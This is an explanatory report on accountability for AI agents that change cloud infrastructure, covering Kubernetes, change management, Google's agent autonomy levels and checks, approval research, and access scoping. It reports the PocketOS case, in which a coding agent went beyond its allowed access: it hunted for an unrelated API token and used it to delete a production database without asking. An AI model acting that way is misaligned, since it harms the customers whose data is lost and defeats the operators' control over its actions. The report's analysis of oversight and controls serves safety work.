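# Accountability for changes that AI agents make to cloud infrastructure

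## What does it mean to be accountable for a change an agent made?

Accountability for a change to a computer system is the ability to establish who allowed the change, who or what made it, what happened, whether anyone can undo it, and who has to answer for the result. Companies have asked these questions about their engineers' work for decades and now have to ask them about AI agents too. An agent is a system that runs on a language model and uses tools to carry out steps it chooses. In cloud operations, agents restart services, resize groups of machines, alter access rights and change which AI model answers a customer, sometimes without a person approving the step.

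In cloud infrastructure, a change is any alteration to a running system's software, configuration, capacity, data or access rights. The established rules for controlling changes mostly predate agents, and they assume that a person made the change, or that a script did by following steps a person wrote. An agent fits neither case well, because it picks steps that nobody wrote in advance and it cannot bear any of the consequences.

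### Cloud infrastructure and desired state

Cloud infrastructure is computing capacity (virtual machines, disks, networks and the software that ties them together) that a company rents from a provider such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google. The company manages it by sending requests to the provider's application programming interface (API), a fixed set of operations that other software can call. *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) describes four usual ways to send these requests, all of which end in the same API calls: a program, typed commands, clicks in a web portal, and infrastructure as code.

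With infrastructure as code, engineers keep a text file that declares what should exist, say three virtual machines behind a firewall. A tool such as Terraform compares the file with its record of what exists and works out the API calls needed to make the cloud match the file. The file helps with accountability because colleagues can review an edit before it takes effect, and the old versions remain. But it covers only changes made through it. *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that these tools don't detect changes from other workflows, so the file can stop matching the cloud before anyone notices.

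A system's desired state is the written description of how it should be. Kubernetes, widely used software for running a cluster (a group of machines that works as one system), is built around this idea. *Controllers*, a page of the Kubernetes documentation, compares controllers to thermostats. Someone sets a temperature, and the thermostat turns the heating on or off to bring the room closer to it. Controllers are programs that run continuously, watch the cluster, and make or request changes to bring it closer to the desired state. They therefore keep enforcing an edit to the desired state after it is made. If the description asks for twelve copies of a program and an engineer shuts four down by hand, a controller starts four more.

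### One request, at 02:14

In a hypothetical case, a company serves a language model to its customers from a Kubernetes cluster, running twelve identical copies. At 02:14, an agent sends a request that cuts the number of copies to eight and changes their image, the packaged software each copy runs, from version 41 to 42. No person approves the request at the time.

The request arrives at the control plane, the part of the cluster that receives change requests, checks them and puts them into effect. The Kubernetes documentation lists authentication as the first step. The server examines the request, typically its headers or a certificate, to link it to a username, and rejects the request if it cannot. It then checks authorisation by looking for a policy that lets this user perform this action on this object. A cluster may have several authorisation modules, and approval from any one of them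 is enough.

Authorisation determines whether the agent may update this particular service, but it does not check the contents of the change, such as the setting of eight copies. Only admission control, the next stage, reads the object itself, and a refusal from any one module stops the request. A rule such as "never fewer than ten copies" would have to be enforced at that stage to affect the agent. Admission modules can also modify a request or fill in defaults, so the cluster does not always store exactly what the agent sent.

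The server then validates the object and writes it to etcd, the database that holds all of the API server's data, according to Kubernetes' overview of its components. The cluster can also keep an audit log, the control plane's record of who requested what, when, and with what result.

So far only the desired state has changed, not the service itself. The copies belong to a Deployment, the Kubernetes object that manages a set of identical copies, and its controller now removes the surplus and replaces old copies with new ones. By default it keeps at least 75 percent of the desired number available and creates no more than 125 percent, so a service with eight desired copies has at least six available and at most ten in total. The controller makes these changes through its own requests. Kubernetes' *Deployments* gives a worked example in which a single change of image leads to six scaling events,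 all recorded under the deployment controller's name. One decision by an agent can therefore leave a trail in which most entries are attributed to ordinary automation.

### Cluster updates, access grants and model-serving changes

The cut from 12 copies to 8 is a cluster update, a change to the cluster's software, configuration or capacity. These updates vary widely, and the size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect. A virtual machine keeps running while a disk is attached, but switching an Azure machine from the "standard" type to "spot" means destroying it and creating another, as Yang and colleagues note, even though the switch changes only one attribute in Terraform.

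Deploying the new image may be more than a cluster update. If version 42 contains a different model, or the same model at a lower numerical precision, the agent has also changed the model-serving configuration, the settings that decide which model answers a request and how. Failed cluster updates tend to be visible because copies crash or requests time out, but a bad model-serving change can leave all eight copies running normally while the answers get worse. The cluster's records give the image's name and version but not its contents, so they are little help in finding this kind of problem.

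An access grant gives a permission, role or credential to a principal, which is any identity that a system can authenticate and authorise, such as a person, a service or an agent. If the agent at 02:14 had instead given a second agent the right to edit everything in the cluster, customers would have noticed nothing at the time. An access grant does its damage through the changes it makes possible, which may come months later and under another principal's name.

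### How organisations already control changes

Site-reliability engineering and change management are both relevant to accountability for an agent's changes. Site-reliability engineering, which Google has used for more than twenty years, treats running live services as an engineering problem. Its practitioners set measured targets for reliability, automate manual work, and write a postmortem after a serious failure. Change management, which is older and more bureaucratic, is the procedure by which an organisation requests, assesses, approves and records changes.

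Much of the vocabulary for describing changes comes from ITIL, widely used guidance on running IT services. *Change Enablement*, Metro State's summary for its university staff, lists ITIL's three types of change. A standard change is routine and low-risk, follows a documented procedure, and is approved in advance. A normal change is assessed and approved each time, in proportion to its risk. An emergency change has to happen as soon as possible, to end a major incident or close a serious security hole, so it is approved quickly and fully reviewed afterwards. Each type has a change authority, the person or group that authorises it. The authority need not be a committee, and ITIL's current version encourages organisations to hand routine decisions to peer review or automated tests.

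The request at 02:14 does not fit neatly into any of these types because it combines two changes. Trimming idle capacity overnight could well be a standard change. ServiceNow, which sells change-management software, adds in *Change types* (2026) that a standard change should have repeatable steps and a proven history of success, and a nightly reduction might have both. If version 42 of the image has never run in this cluster, it has no such history, so that half of the request is a normal change. If version 41 had been crashing, the same half might have counted as an emergency change. Because both changes were in one request, a company that had pre-approved "scaling by the agent" may have let a new software version through as well.

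Pre-approved changes still need a record. NIST, the US standards institute, sets out a nine-step procedure in its *Guide for Security-Focused Configuration Management of Information Systems* (2021): request the change, record the request, decide whether it needs control, analyse its effect on security, test it, approve it, implement it, verify it and close it. A pre-approved change skips further analysis and approval, but someone still notes its status on the request. Unscheduled changes go to the approving board as soon as is practical after they are made. NIST also notes that, without access restrictions to enforce the procedure, anyone with sufficient rights can make a change outside it.

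The resulting change record links a change to its reason, approver, executor, prior state, result and plan for rollback (returning to an earlier state). NIST's sample request form also has fields for other systems the change will affect and the expected impact of not making it. The form in Carnegie Mellon University's *CRR Supplemental Resource Guide Volume 3 Configuration and Change Management* (2016), which came from work for the US Department of Homeland Security, adds a justification for any emergency. In the invented case, a usable record would have to include at least the prior state (twelve copies on version 41), which policy or person allowed each half of the request, and how to restore both the number of copies and the image.

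Both forms were plainly designed for people to fill in. NIST's has a line for the "personnel involved" and another for signatures, and neither form has a place to record the model an agent ran on or its instructions. According to the Carnegie Mellon guide, whoever deals with an unauthorised change should also find out who made it, whether it matched what was approved, and whether it was accidental or intentional. Only the last question is hard to answer when an agent made the change. The nearest workable substitute is probably to ask whether the change followed from the agent's instructions, from something it misread, or from neither.

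### How widely agents make changes in 2026

The share of changes that agents make depends on what counts as a change. Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, announced in June 2026 that coding agents triggered more than half of all deployments to its infrastructure, up from less than three percent six months earlier. Vercel later updated one of its posts to say the share was above 50 percent as of September. A deployment here means putting a version of an application online, and the blogger paddo (2026), in *The Rollback Is the Product*, cautions that the count includes previews, which agents generate in large numbers. The figure shows who starts changes on one platform, but it is weak evidence about who alters production systems. Vercel's own operations agent, by contrast, is read-only by default and recommends fixes for a person to approve.

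The evidence for live infrastructure is less numerical. According to Li and colleagues, Microsoft's Azure, Amazon's AWS and Google Cloud all now offer agents for operating and troubleshooting cloud systems. *AI in SRE*, by Malesevic and Heiser, reports that agents inside Google investigate incidents and in some cases mitigate them autonomously, but it gives no count of those cases. Google has devised a scale of autonomy levels to track how far its systems act alone. LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, is more cautious. *How we build an autonomous SRE Agent for Kubernetes Deployments* (Johanson, 2026) describes an agent that can read the company's whole cluster but needs a person to approve, edit or reject every write. Under that system, the 02:14 request would have waited in a Slack channel until somebody looked at it.

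### Five demands

Together, these practices require five things of a change: authority, attribution, reconstruction, reversal and answerability. A company can meet four of these requirements and miss the fifth, so it needs to check each one separately.

An agent has authority for a change if someone entitled to allow it did so beforehand, either for that change alone or for a class of changes. Suppose a company's written rule lets the agent reduce a service at night to no fewer than ten copies, but nobody turned that rule into an admission check. The agent's account has the access needed to update the service, so Kubernetes accepts its request to cut to eight. Even if the log is accurate, the agent's reasoning is on file, an engineer restores the old state by morning, and the head of the platform team takes responsibility, the agent acted without authority. It only had access, and a log of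 accepted requests cannot show whether an agent also had authority.

For attribution, the records must identify both the agent and the principal it acted for. Kubernetes uses usernames in its request logs but, according to its documentation, stores no other information about users, so the usefulness of a logged name depends on how the company manages its accounts. If the agent shares an account with a nightly script and two engineers, any of the four could have made a properly approved change logged at 02:14. Attribution overlaps with reconstruction here, because a full record of the agent's session would often show whether it ran the command, but someone would have to suspect the agent before thinking to check that record.

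Reconstruction requires enough evidence to work out afterwards what information the agent had, what it did and in what order, and what followed. This takes both the audit log and an agent trace, which is the record of the agent's inputs, written reasoning, tool calls and tool results. If the company deletes traces after a week and a large customer complains after two weeks, the company can still confirm that the change was properly approved and identify the agent, but it can't establish why the agent chose eight copies. It can't tell, for example, whether the agent read a traffic graph correctly or read the graph for a different service. The Kubernetes rollout history doesn't fill this gap, because changing the number of copies doesn't create a revision. Even for changes that do, the column for the cause shows "none" unless a person or a tool has supplied one. Li and colleagues describe a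 similar loss at the cloud provider, which receives individual API calls without the purpose that connected them.

A reversal can appear to succeed but leave part of the change in place. Suppose version 42 turns out to be faulty and an engineer rolls the Deployment back. Kubernetes restores the earlier image but not the earlier number of copies, because a rollback covers only the template for the copies. The service is now running version 41 on eight copies, a combination nobody chose, shortly before the morning's traffic arrives. To meet the demand for reversal, the company needs proof that the whole earlier state has been restored, or could have been. Restoring the image also does nothing for customers whose requests failed overnight. Effects like these cannot simply be reversed and need compensation instead, meaning a new action that offsets them.

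Answerability means that some person or organisation has to explain the change, repair the damage and accept the consequences. The other four demands can all be met without it. For example, the team that runs the cluster may point to the team that set the agent its task, and that team may point to an engineer who approved this class of change and has since left. Li and colleagues give a harder case, in which one agent tries to permanently destroy a virtual machine while another tries to destroy and replace it. Both keep retrying when a step fails. Depending on the timing, either the first agent destroys the replacement, or the second brings back a machine that the first was meant to remove. Even if both agents had valid permission and the logs show every call, nobody decided the outcome. Somebody therefore has to answer for the machine, in addition to whoever answers for each agent.

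## When may an agent change a live system without asking?

The agent that cut a service to eight copies at 02:14 had authority only if someone had approved that class of change in advance, because no person looked at the request. Google has published an account of when the agents that respond to incidents in its own systems need a person to approve each change, and when they may make changes within a class approved in advance.

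### Google's autonomy levels

In a Google white paper also titled *AI in SRE*, Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues divide incident handling into five functions. An agent's autonomy level depends on which functions software performs instead of a person.

| Level | Monitor | Investigate | Approve | Carry out | Direct a multi-step repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Software | Person | Person | Person | Person |
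| L1, assisted | Software | Software | Person | Person | Person |
| L2, partial | Software | Software | Person | Software | Person |
| L3, high | Software | Software | Software | Software | Person |
| L4, full | Software | Software | Software | Software | Software |

An L1 agent suggests a cause, and an engineer decides what to do and does it by hand. An L2 agent can make the change itself once an engineer has approved the plan. An L3 agent can act without approval, but only to take bounded actions in well-defined situations, and people often get a notification. An L4 agent plans a sequence of actions, checks the effect of each, tries something else if the first attempt fails, and continues until the system is stable.

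The step from L2 to L3 matters most for accountability, because up to L2 a person has agreed to each change. Google regards L2 as temporary for its agents. According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, an agent operates at L2 either because a safety check has failed or for a short period while people come to trust the safeguards.

Google wants more evidence before promoting an agent to each higher level. L1 requires little more than investigation tools and people who use them. For L2, engineers must be confident that the agent proposes correct actions, and they need a safe way to carry them out. For L3, the agent must show a sustained and statistically significant success rate on Golden data, Google's term for records of past incidents that human experts have verified. L4 also requires the agent to handle complex incidents from start to finish.

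A proposed repair counts as correct only if it matches the verified answer exactly, including the program and version, so an agent that suggests a rollback without naming the right ones gets no credit. A language model separately grades the agent's reasoning along the way. Google runs these evaluations every night on recent incidents and uses them to decide whether to release a new version of an agent.

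Google has not published the pass mark, though, or the number of incidents an agent must get right, so outsiders can't judge how reliable an L3 agent is. The way Google collects the Golden data may also introduce errors. When an engineer declares an incident mitigated, the system suggests what the mitigation was, and the engineer accepts, edits or rejects the suggestion. A tired engineer might accept a wrong suggestion, which would add an error to the data later used to justify removing engineers' approval. Papapanagiotou and colleagues give no figure for how often this happens.

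### AI Operator and Actus

Google splits the work between an agent that diagnoses the problem and a service that carries out the change. The agent, AI Operator, responds to alerts first. It runs several investigations in parallel, settles on a probable cause and picks a repair. It works at L2 for critical operations and at L3 for minor incidents. AI Operator can't run scripts directly against production and has to send its request to Actus, which checks and executes it. Papapanagiotou and colleagues also call Actus an "Actuation Agent", but they describe its safety limits as deterministic and under human control, so it is closer to ordinary automation than to an agent that chooses its own steps.

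Suppose a group of machines, which Google calls a cell, starts returning errors. AI Operator proposes to drain the cell, which means taking it off the load balancer so that traffic goes elsewhere. The request would pass through Actus as follows.

1. **Plan.** Actus offers AI Operator a filtered list of permitted tools, such as draining traffic or adding capacity. AI Operator submits the action it wants, and Actus fills in the missing parameters and turns the request into a concrete plan.
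2. **Dry run.** Actus runs the plan in a mode that predicts the outcome without altering anything. Google requires every system that agents may use to support this. Here the prediction should reveal whether the remaining cells can absorb the traffic.
3. **Open incident.** Actus checks that the action targets an incident that is currently open, so an agent can't drain a cell without a recorded problem to justify it.
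4. **Concurrent actions.** It then looks for other actions under way at the same time. Two agents that each drain one cell may both be acting safely by their own calculations and still leave a region short of capacity.
5. **Risk score.** Google's risk assessment takes in current deployments, active incidents, the time of day and how much of its error budget the service has left. (An error budget is the amount of failure a service can have before it misses its reliability target.) Draining a cell might be low-risk on an ordinary night and high-risk at a regional traffic peak.
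6. **Downgrade.** If AI Operator asked to act at L3 and the risk score is elevated, or production looks abnormal, Actus lowers the request to L2. It holds the change and asks an engineer to approve it.
7. **Monitoring.** After executing the plan, Actus keeps polling the infrastructure to see whether the action worked. AI Operator waits for a set period and, if the alert hasn't cleared, investigates again and chooses another repair. When it can't find the cause, or the case falls outside its limits, it hands the incident and its notes to a person.

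Engineers can also step in at any point using what Google calls the Red Button. It lets them pause every agent action in progress, block new ones, or withdraw L3 permission across all of Google's systems at once. Withdrawing L3 is the mildest option because agents can still investigate and propose repairs, while people decide whether to act.

Because of this division, AI Operator cannot raise its own autonomy level by being confident. But the checks mostly establish whether an action is safe, so the wrong action can still pass them. If AI Operator misreads the logs and asks to drain a healthy cell at a quiet hour, the dry run could succeed, the incident would be open, and the risk score might well be low. The drain would go ahead, and the fault would continue elsewhere.

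Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe only when agents may make repairs without asking. Routine changes, such as trimming capacity at night or replacing the model that a service runs, need some other source of authority. The 02:14 request was not a response to an incident, so it would fail the third check and presumably go to an engineer.

### Google's figures on faster mitigation

Papapanagiotou and colleagues report two reductions in mean time to mitigate, the average time it takes to stop an incident's effects. A tool that gives the on-call engineer a probable cause and steps for checking it cut the time by 10 percent. Google measured this in an A/B test that compared incidents with and without the tool. A set of dashboards that assemble evidence for each incident cut the time by roughly 44 percent for the incidents they support.

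In both cases software helped a person who then decided what to do, so neither figure measures what happens when an agent acts alone. Google published both figures itself, without the number of incidents or a margin of error, and incidents that the dashboards support may be easier to diagnose than the rest. Google reports that AI Operator has run on thousands of incidents, but doesn't report its success rate, how many L3 actions it has taken or any harm it has caused. The published evidence for letting agents act without approval therefore consists of a careful design and an internal test whose results are not public.

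### Does approval make changes safer?

Most research on approval predates AI agents and concerns people approving other people's changes. Much of it comes from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme that has been part of Google Cloud since 2018 and surveys people who build and run software. In its work on approval, DORA has mainly criticised the change advisory board, a committee that reviews proposed changes from outside the team.

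The best-known result comes from the 2018 book *Accelerate*, by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, which used DORA-related surveys from 2014 to 2017. As quoted in Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*, the book found that approval by an outside body was correlated with slower delivery and recovery, but not with the share of changes that failed. DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019) surveyed almost 1,000 new respondents and again found no evidence that more formal approval was associated with fewer failures. Extra approvals slowed teams down, so they released larger batches less often, and larger batches were associated with more failures. A process that everyone understood was associated with better speed and stability.

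The survey has limits that weaken its finding of "no evidence". Respondents estimated the failure rate of the main application they worked on. In the published results, three of the four performance groups have the same median, a band of 0 to 15 percent, so a board that cut failures from 8 percent to 6 could have had little effect on the results. About half the respondents were in North America, and 38 percent worked in the technology industry. Companies also sometimes introduce these boards after a run of failed deployments, according to Octopus Deploy, which sells deployment software and dislikes the boards. If companies add boards where changes were already failing, any benefit would be hard to see in a survey taken at one moment.

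Better data comes from *Implementing technology change*, published in February 2021 by Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). It analysed more than a million changes that a sample of financial firms made to live systems in 2019. Boards approved over 90 percent of the major changes they reviewed, and some rejected none all year, according to the passage quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*. Most firms had told the FCA they were confident in their ability to assess risks. The law firm Osborne Clarke reports that the FCA suspected response bias, because its other findings did not support that confidence.

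However, a high approval rate does not by itself show that a board is missing bad changes. Another law firm, Pinsent Masons, reports the FCA's finding that 1.6 percent of all changes and 3.8 percent of major changes caused an incident. If about 4 percent of proposals are bad, a board that catches every one will still approve about 96 percent. Teams may also fix or withdraw weak proposals before the board sees them. The boards that rejected nothing are more worrying. Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* records the FCA's suggestion that boards might be doing "flight control", keeping changes from interfering with each other, more than checking their quality, which could explain the absence of rejections.

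Other findings suggest that approval has some value. The FCA found that firms with longer-established governance had higher rates of successful change, according to Regulation Tomorrow. Forrester's *The New Change Management* found that effective change management was strongly correlated with availability, but sending every change to a board was not correlated with better availability or fewer failures. Distant committees therefore probably add little when they review everything. None of this research tested whether human approval makes an agent's change to a live system safer.

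### Peer review and separation of duties

DORA's *Streamlining change approval* advises teams to keep approval by having a colleague review each change during development, and to use automated tests and monitoring to catch problems the colleague misses. A colleague close to the work is more likely than an outside reviewer to understand what a change will do, and their review adds less delay.

Peer review can also satisfy separation of duties, a common regulatory requirement that someone other than the author approve a change, so that no one person controls the whole process. Traditionally, a board has given that approval. DORA says a colleague can give it instead, provided that the team's development platform records both the review and the approval.

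The requirement is harder to apply when an agent is the author. If an engineer tells an agent to replace an image and then approves the agent's request, the log contains two identities but only one person has exercised judgement. It would be safer to treat the engineer as the author and have a colleague approve. Having a second agent approve may not help much, because two agents built on the same model can miss the same problems. For code, Papapanagiotou and colleagues require strict isolation between the agent that writes it and the agent that defines the tests or reviews the output, so that one agent's mistaken assumptions don't pass into the other's work. This reduces the risk of a shared error, but neither agent can answer for the decision.

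### More changes to review

DORA's latest annual survey, *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), suggests that reviewers now face more changes and that those changes are less stable. Nearly 5,000 people responded between 13 June and 21 July 2025. DORA recruited them through blog posts, email, social media and word of mouth, and added a panel to reach groups it would otherwise have missed. It measured AI adoption by how much people relied on AI at work, trusted its output and turned to it to solve problems.

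Among people in similar circumstances, those who had adopted AI more reported higher throughput (more changes reaching production) but also more instability (deployments that needed immediate repair or unplanned follow-up work). In the previous year's survey, each 25 percent increase in adoption was associated with an estimated 7.2 percent rise in instability and a 1.5 percent drop in throughput, so only the link with throughput has reversed. DORA also tested whether faster delivery makes up for the instability by letting teams fix faults sooner, and found no evidence that it does.

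DORA warns that these results are comparisons and shouldn't be read as effects, because a single survey can't establish what caused what. The results also concern people who use AI in their work, mostly on software, and provide little evidence about agents that restart services or alter clusters.

Newer data from companies that sell development tools is mixed. Faros AI followed about 22,000 developers over two years and found that the probability of a production incident per merged change had more than tripled, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Is Accelerating Software Development*. In the same period, the number of changes merged without review rose by 31.3 percent. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) describes a more encouraging trend in CircleCI's data for August 2026. Builds on teams' main branches were succeeding more often after a five-year low,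 and developers were fixing broken builds sooner. CircleCI measures what happens before release, so its data can improve even when problems in production are increasing.

### For and against approving each change

The main argument for asking a person is that they may know something the agent doesn't. An engineer might remember that a large customer is launching a product at six in the morning, which no traffic graph from the previous night would show. Some evidence suggests that reviewers still find problems when companies use coding agents. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* summarises a study of over 700 software companies by Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard. After companies introduced coding agents, the share of proposed code changes that reviewers sent back for more work nearly doubled, and comments per proposal rose by 35 percent. Worse proposals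 may explain part of these increases, but reviewers do not appear to be approving changes automatically.

Approval also identifies a person who can later explain why the change seemed reasonable. This is more useful if that person had the authority to accept the risk. Wang and Liu (2026), in *Software Engineering in the Agent Era*, distinguish that authority from taking part in an approval workflow. Several people may approve a change that one manager could have pushed through without them, whereas a safety officer whose consent nobody can normally waive has independent authority, even as one of many approvers. Wang and Liu's framework is theoretical and they have not yet tested it, but the distinction is useful because approval software usually counts approvals.

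The first argument against requiring approval is the volume of changes to review. In Chen and Stratton's data, the average time from proposing a code change to merging it rose by 49 percent after the introduction of agents, and companies put 14 percent more of their staff on review. Code changes by agents wait more than five times as long for review as other changes, according to LinearB data reported in ETN's *Tekoäly kirjoittaa koodia nopeammin kuin ihminen ehtii tarkastaa*. One reason is that an agent's change may have no clear owner to see it through review. An outage can't wait a few days as a code change can. Google gives the agents that gather context for a new alert only about two minutes, because any delay in mitigation is harmful. An engineer who has to wake up, log in and read a plan will often take longer than that.

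Fatigue is harder to measure. Papapanagiotou and colleagues predict that reviewing four to ten times as much code line by line would tire reviewers and lead to rubber-stamping. This is plausible given the FCA's figures. When 1.6 percent of changes cause an incident, an approver who agrees to everything is right more than 98 times in 100. Approvers rarely see a bad proposal, so they get little practice at spotting one and have little reason to look closely at the next. The problem gets worse if the agent improves, because bad proposals become even rarer.

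Organisations have not agreed on when an agent may change a live system without asking. In a 2026 PagerDuty survey, 44 percent of organisations required human involvement when AI fixes a problem that directly affects customers, according to Playtech's *Inteligența artificială scrie cod în câteva minute*.

### Approving classes of change

Papapanagiotou and colleagues address the problems of volume and fatigue by having people approve designs, intent and policies, and letting software check individual changes against them. Before agents were common, regulators and researchers had reached a similar position on changes made by people. Morgan Lewis' *FCA Publishes Report on Implementing Technology Change* (2021) lists automated approval for smaller operational changes and better use of boards for risky ones among the steps drawn from the FCA's review. DORA describes treating all changes equally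 as a common mistake that takes attention away from the changes that need it.

The class "scaling by the agent" is too broad, as the 02:14 request showed. A usable version might allow the agent to reduce only this service, between midnight and 05:00, to no fewer than ten copies, with the image unchanged and no other change in progress. Software can check each condition before the change takes effect. The cut to eight copies would fail the check on the minimum, and the new image would go to a person because it falls outside the class.

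Approving a whole class of changes saves time but also concentrates risk. If an engineer sets the minimum too low, the same mistake can recur every night until somebody notices, whereas misjudging a single change does harm only once. If the company replaces the model its agent runs on, the agent's good record comes from the old model, so a sensible policy would suspend the class until the new version passes the same evaluation. Changes that each stay within their limits can also do damage together, which is why Google adds rate limits and automatic cut-offs to the check for concurrent actions.

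Approving classes of changes in advance works least well for faults nobody has seen before, where an agent would be most useful. An L3 agent leaves such faults to people. An L4 agent would handle them by devising its own sequence of steps, which no one could approve in advance as a class because no one would know what the steps were. People could still approve outer limits, such as which tools the agent may use and how much capacity must always remain, but it is doubtful that this would authorize the particular steps. The question will become practical if Google or anyone else starts running L4 agents on important systems. Google reports AI Operator only at L2 and L3.

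### What an approval record has to show

A log entry that reads "approved", with a name and a time, shows that someone pressed a button. To be evidence of authority, the record must also show what that person agreed to and why they were entitled to agree. Wang and Liu want to trace a change from its reason and the person who authorised it to what it altered, how it was verified, and who accepted the remaining risk.

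For a single change, the approval record should contain the exact plan, including versions and quantities, the state of the system when the approver looked at it, and what the approver saw, such as the dry-run result and the risk score. Malesevic and Heiser note that Google requires its agents to explain which options they considered and rejected. An approver who never saw those alternatives has made a less informed decision than one who did. If an engineer approves a capacity cut at 02:20 and the agent carries it out at 04:00, after a colleague has moved traffic onto the service, the approval was for a system in a different state. The approval should expire, or the agent should have to ask again.

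When a policy covers a class of changes, the record should include the version in force at the time, who approved it, the evidence they relied on and the date it lapses. It should also include the result of every check on the individual change, because the policy alone can't show that the change fell within it. When a service like Actus lowers a request from L3 to L2, the record should give the reason for the downgrade and the engineer's answer. Google stores the trace of every AI Operator run, which could supply the agent's part of the record.

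The record should include refusals as well, so that a company can see whether its approvers ever reject a plan and how long they spend on one before accepting it. The company could also occasionally send them a plan with a deliberate fault, in a setting where approving it does no harm, and record whether they catch it. An approver who takes four seconds to accept a cut to eight copies, when the written minimum is ten, has not exercised any judgement of their own, even though the change record names them.

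## How should access granted to an agent, or by an agent, be limited and recorded?

An approval record shows what a person agreed to, but the control plane enforces only the permissions attached to the agent's account. An agent receives these permissions when somebody gives it a role or a credential. If they include editing roles, the agent can also grant access to a person, another agent or itself. An agent's permissions limit the damage it can do, but an agent that can grant access may be able to raise that limit.

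### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the database holding PocketOS customers' live data. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, published the next day, the company's founder, Crane, identifies the agent as Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

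The agent was doing a routine task in staging, an environment for trying out changes before they reach customers. It ran into a credential mismatch and decided, without asking anyone, to fix it by deleting a volume, a storage disk that PocketOS rented from the cloud provider Railway. It searched for an API token, a string of characters that authenticates whoever sends it, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it worked for every operation in Railway's API.

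A single request then deleted the production volume, which Crane says took nine seconds. The API did not require confirmation. When Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion, it wrote that it had guessed only staging would be affected, and it listed the instructions it had broken. An explanation produced afterwards is weak evidence of why the agent acted. The instructions matter more, because they were only text in the agent's prompt and nothing in Railway's API enforced them.

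The backups seemed to have been deleted along with the volume, so PocketOS restored the newest copy Crane could find, which was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental firms to collect cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest.

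Early reports relied on Crane's post and wrongly described the data as permanently lost. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) corrected the outlet's earlier story and quoted Crane's announcement that Railway had recovered the data. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, confirmed the recovery to ABC News, as Leib (2026) reported in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

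Railway published its own explanation, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the following Tuesday. In it, Abdelwahab writes that the token had account-wide access, the broadest kind Railway issues, and that the agent used it on an older part of the API that deleted volumes immediately. The same deletion in Railway's web dashboard would have been delayed by 48 hours. The request also made the backups look unavailable to the customer, although Railway keeps its own off-site copies for disasters.

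### Where Crane and Railway disagree

Crane wrote that nobody could limit a Railway token by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens already existed, but admitted that the page for creating one didn't make the choice obvious. Each is partly right. Railway's current guide to credentials lists account tokens, which reach everything their owner can reach, workspace tokens, and project tokens, which reach one environment of one project. These types differ in where a token works, and the guide describes no token that can only manage domains. If Crane's domains belonged to the production environment, a project token for that environment might still have been able to delete the database. In a forum thread started by mariocodesforfun, another Railway customer asked for read-only tokens because of the risk from agents.

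The accounts also differ on the backups. Crane reasonably believed that the request had destroyed them, since Railway's *Backups* lists as a limitation that wiping a volume deletes all of its backups. Abdelwahab says they only appeared to be gone. He doesn't specify whether the recovered data came from PocketOS's own backups or from Railway's disaster copies, so the case is poor evidence that a customer's backups survive this kind of deletion.

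Cooper says that his team restored the data within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane, and Crane later said much the same. But Crane had publicly alerted Cooper within ten minutes of the deletion, and he quotes a reply from Cooper. Recovery came more than 30 hours after the deletion, and the rental firms had to work without their data until then.

Accounts also differ on whether anyone gave the agent this access. Cooper described a customer's AI that had been "granted" a token with full permissions. Crane told critics that the agent had found the access and that he hadn't given it any, according to ACS, an Australian professional body for IT workers. Crane is right that nobody authorised the agent to use the token. In practice, though, an agent has access through every credential it can read, so a company that wants to know what its agent can do has to check the files on the machine where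 it runs as well as the agent's official permissions.

### What the 48-hour delay changes

Railway (2025) introduced the 48-hour delay in August 2025, eight months before the PocketOS deletion, for people who had deleted the wrong volume. Deletions through the API still took effect immediately. Railway extended the delay to the API in *Changelog #0288* (2026), published a week after the incident.

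The two-day delay lets the customer reverse a deletion, but it doesn't limit the token's permissions. An agent with an account-wide token can still request the deletion of any volume in the account, and somebody has to notice before the deletion becomes final. If the agent requests a deletion on a Friday afternoon, the customer has until Sunday afternoon to reverse it. PocketOS would easily have noticed in time, because its customers couldn't work, but a company might not notice the loss of an archive that it opens once a month.

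### Narrow scopes

The usual rule for limiting access is least privilege, which means giving a principal only the permissions its work requires. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a report that followed an international AI safety meeting in Singapore, apply the rule to an agent's current task instead of to the agent in general. The permissions should change with the task, and any wider access should need explicit authorisation. An agent repairing a staging environment would then have no access to production.

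Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization* (role-based access control) explains that a role can limit access to a single object, or to one part of an object. In the 02:14 example, the company could have let its agent update only the "scale" part of one Deployment, which holds the number of copies. Kubernetes would then have refused the 02:14 request, because it also changed the image. The company would still need an admission check to enforce the minimum of ten copies and the permitted hours.

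Limits can also disappear between the policy that a person approves and the credential that a system issues. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, give the example of a user who lets an agent email one summary to Alice. The system issues a credential that allows the agent to send mail, and the mail server accepts it correctly for any message to anyone. Zhou and Zhang express the requirement as a condition on sets. In simplified form, if P is the set of effects that the approved policy allows, and E is the set of effects that the credentials and checks allow in practice, then

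E ⊆ P

must hold. For Crane's token, P contained adding and removing domains, and E contained every operation in Railway's API.

Similarly, when an agent chooses how to do a task, Zhou and Zhang want it to look first for a plan that needs only the permissions it already has, and to ask for more only if it can't find one. By Crane's account, Cursor instead decided to delete a volume and then looked for a credential that would let it.

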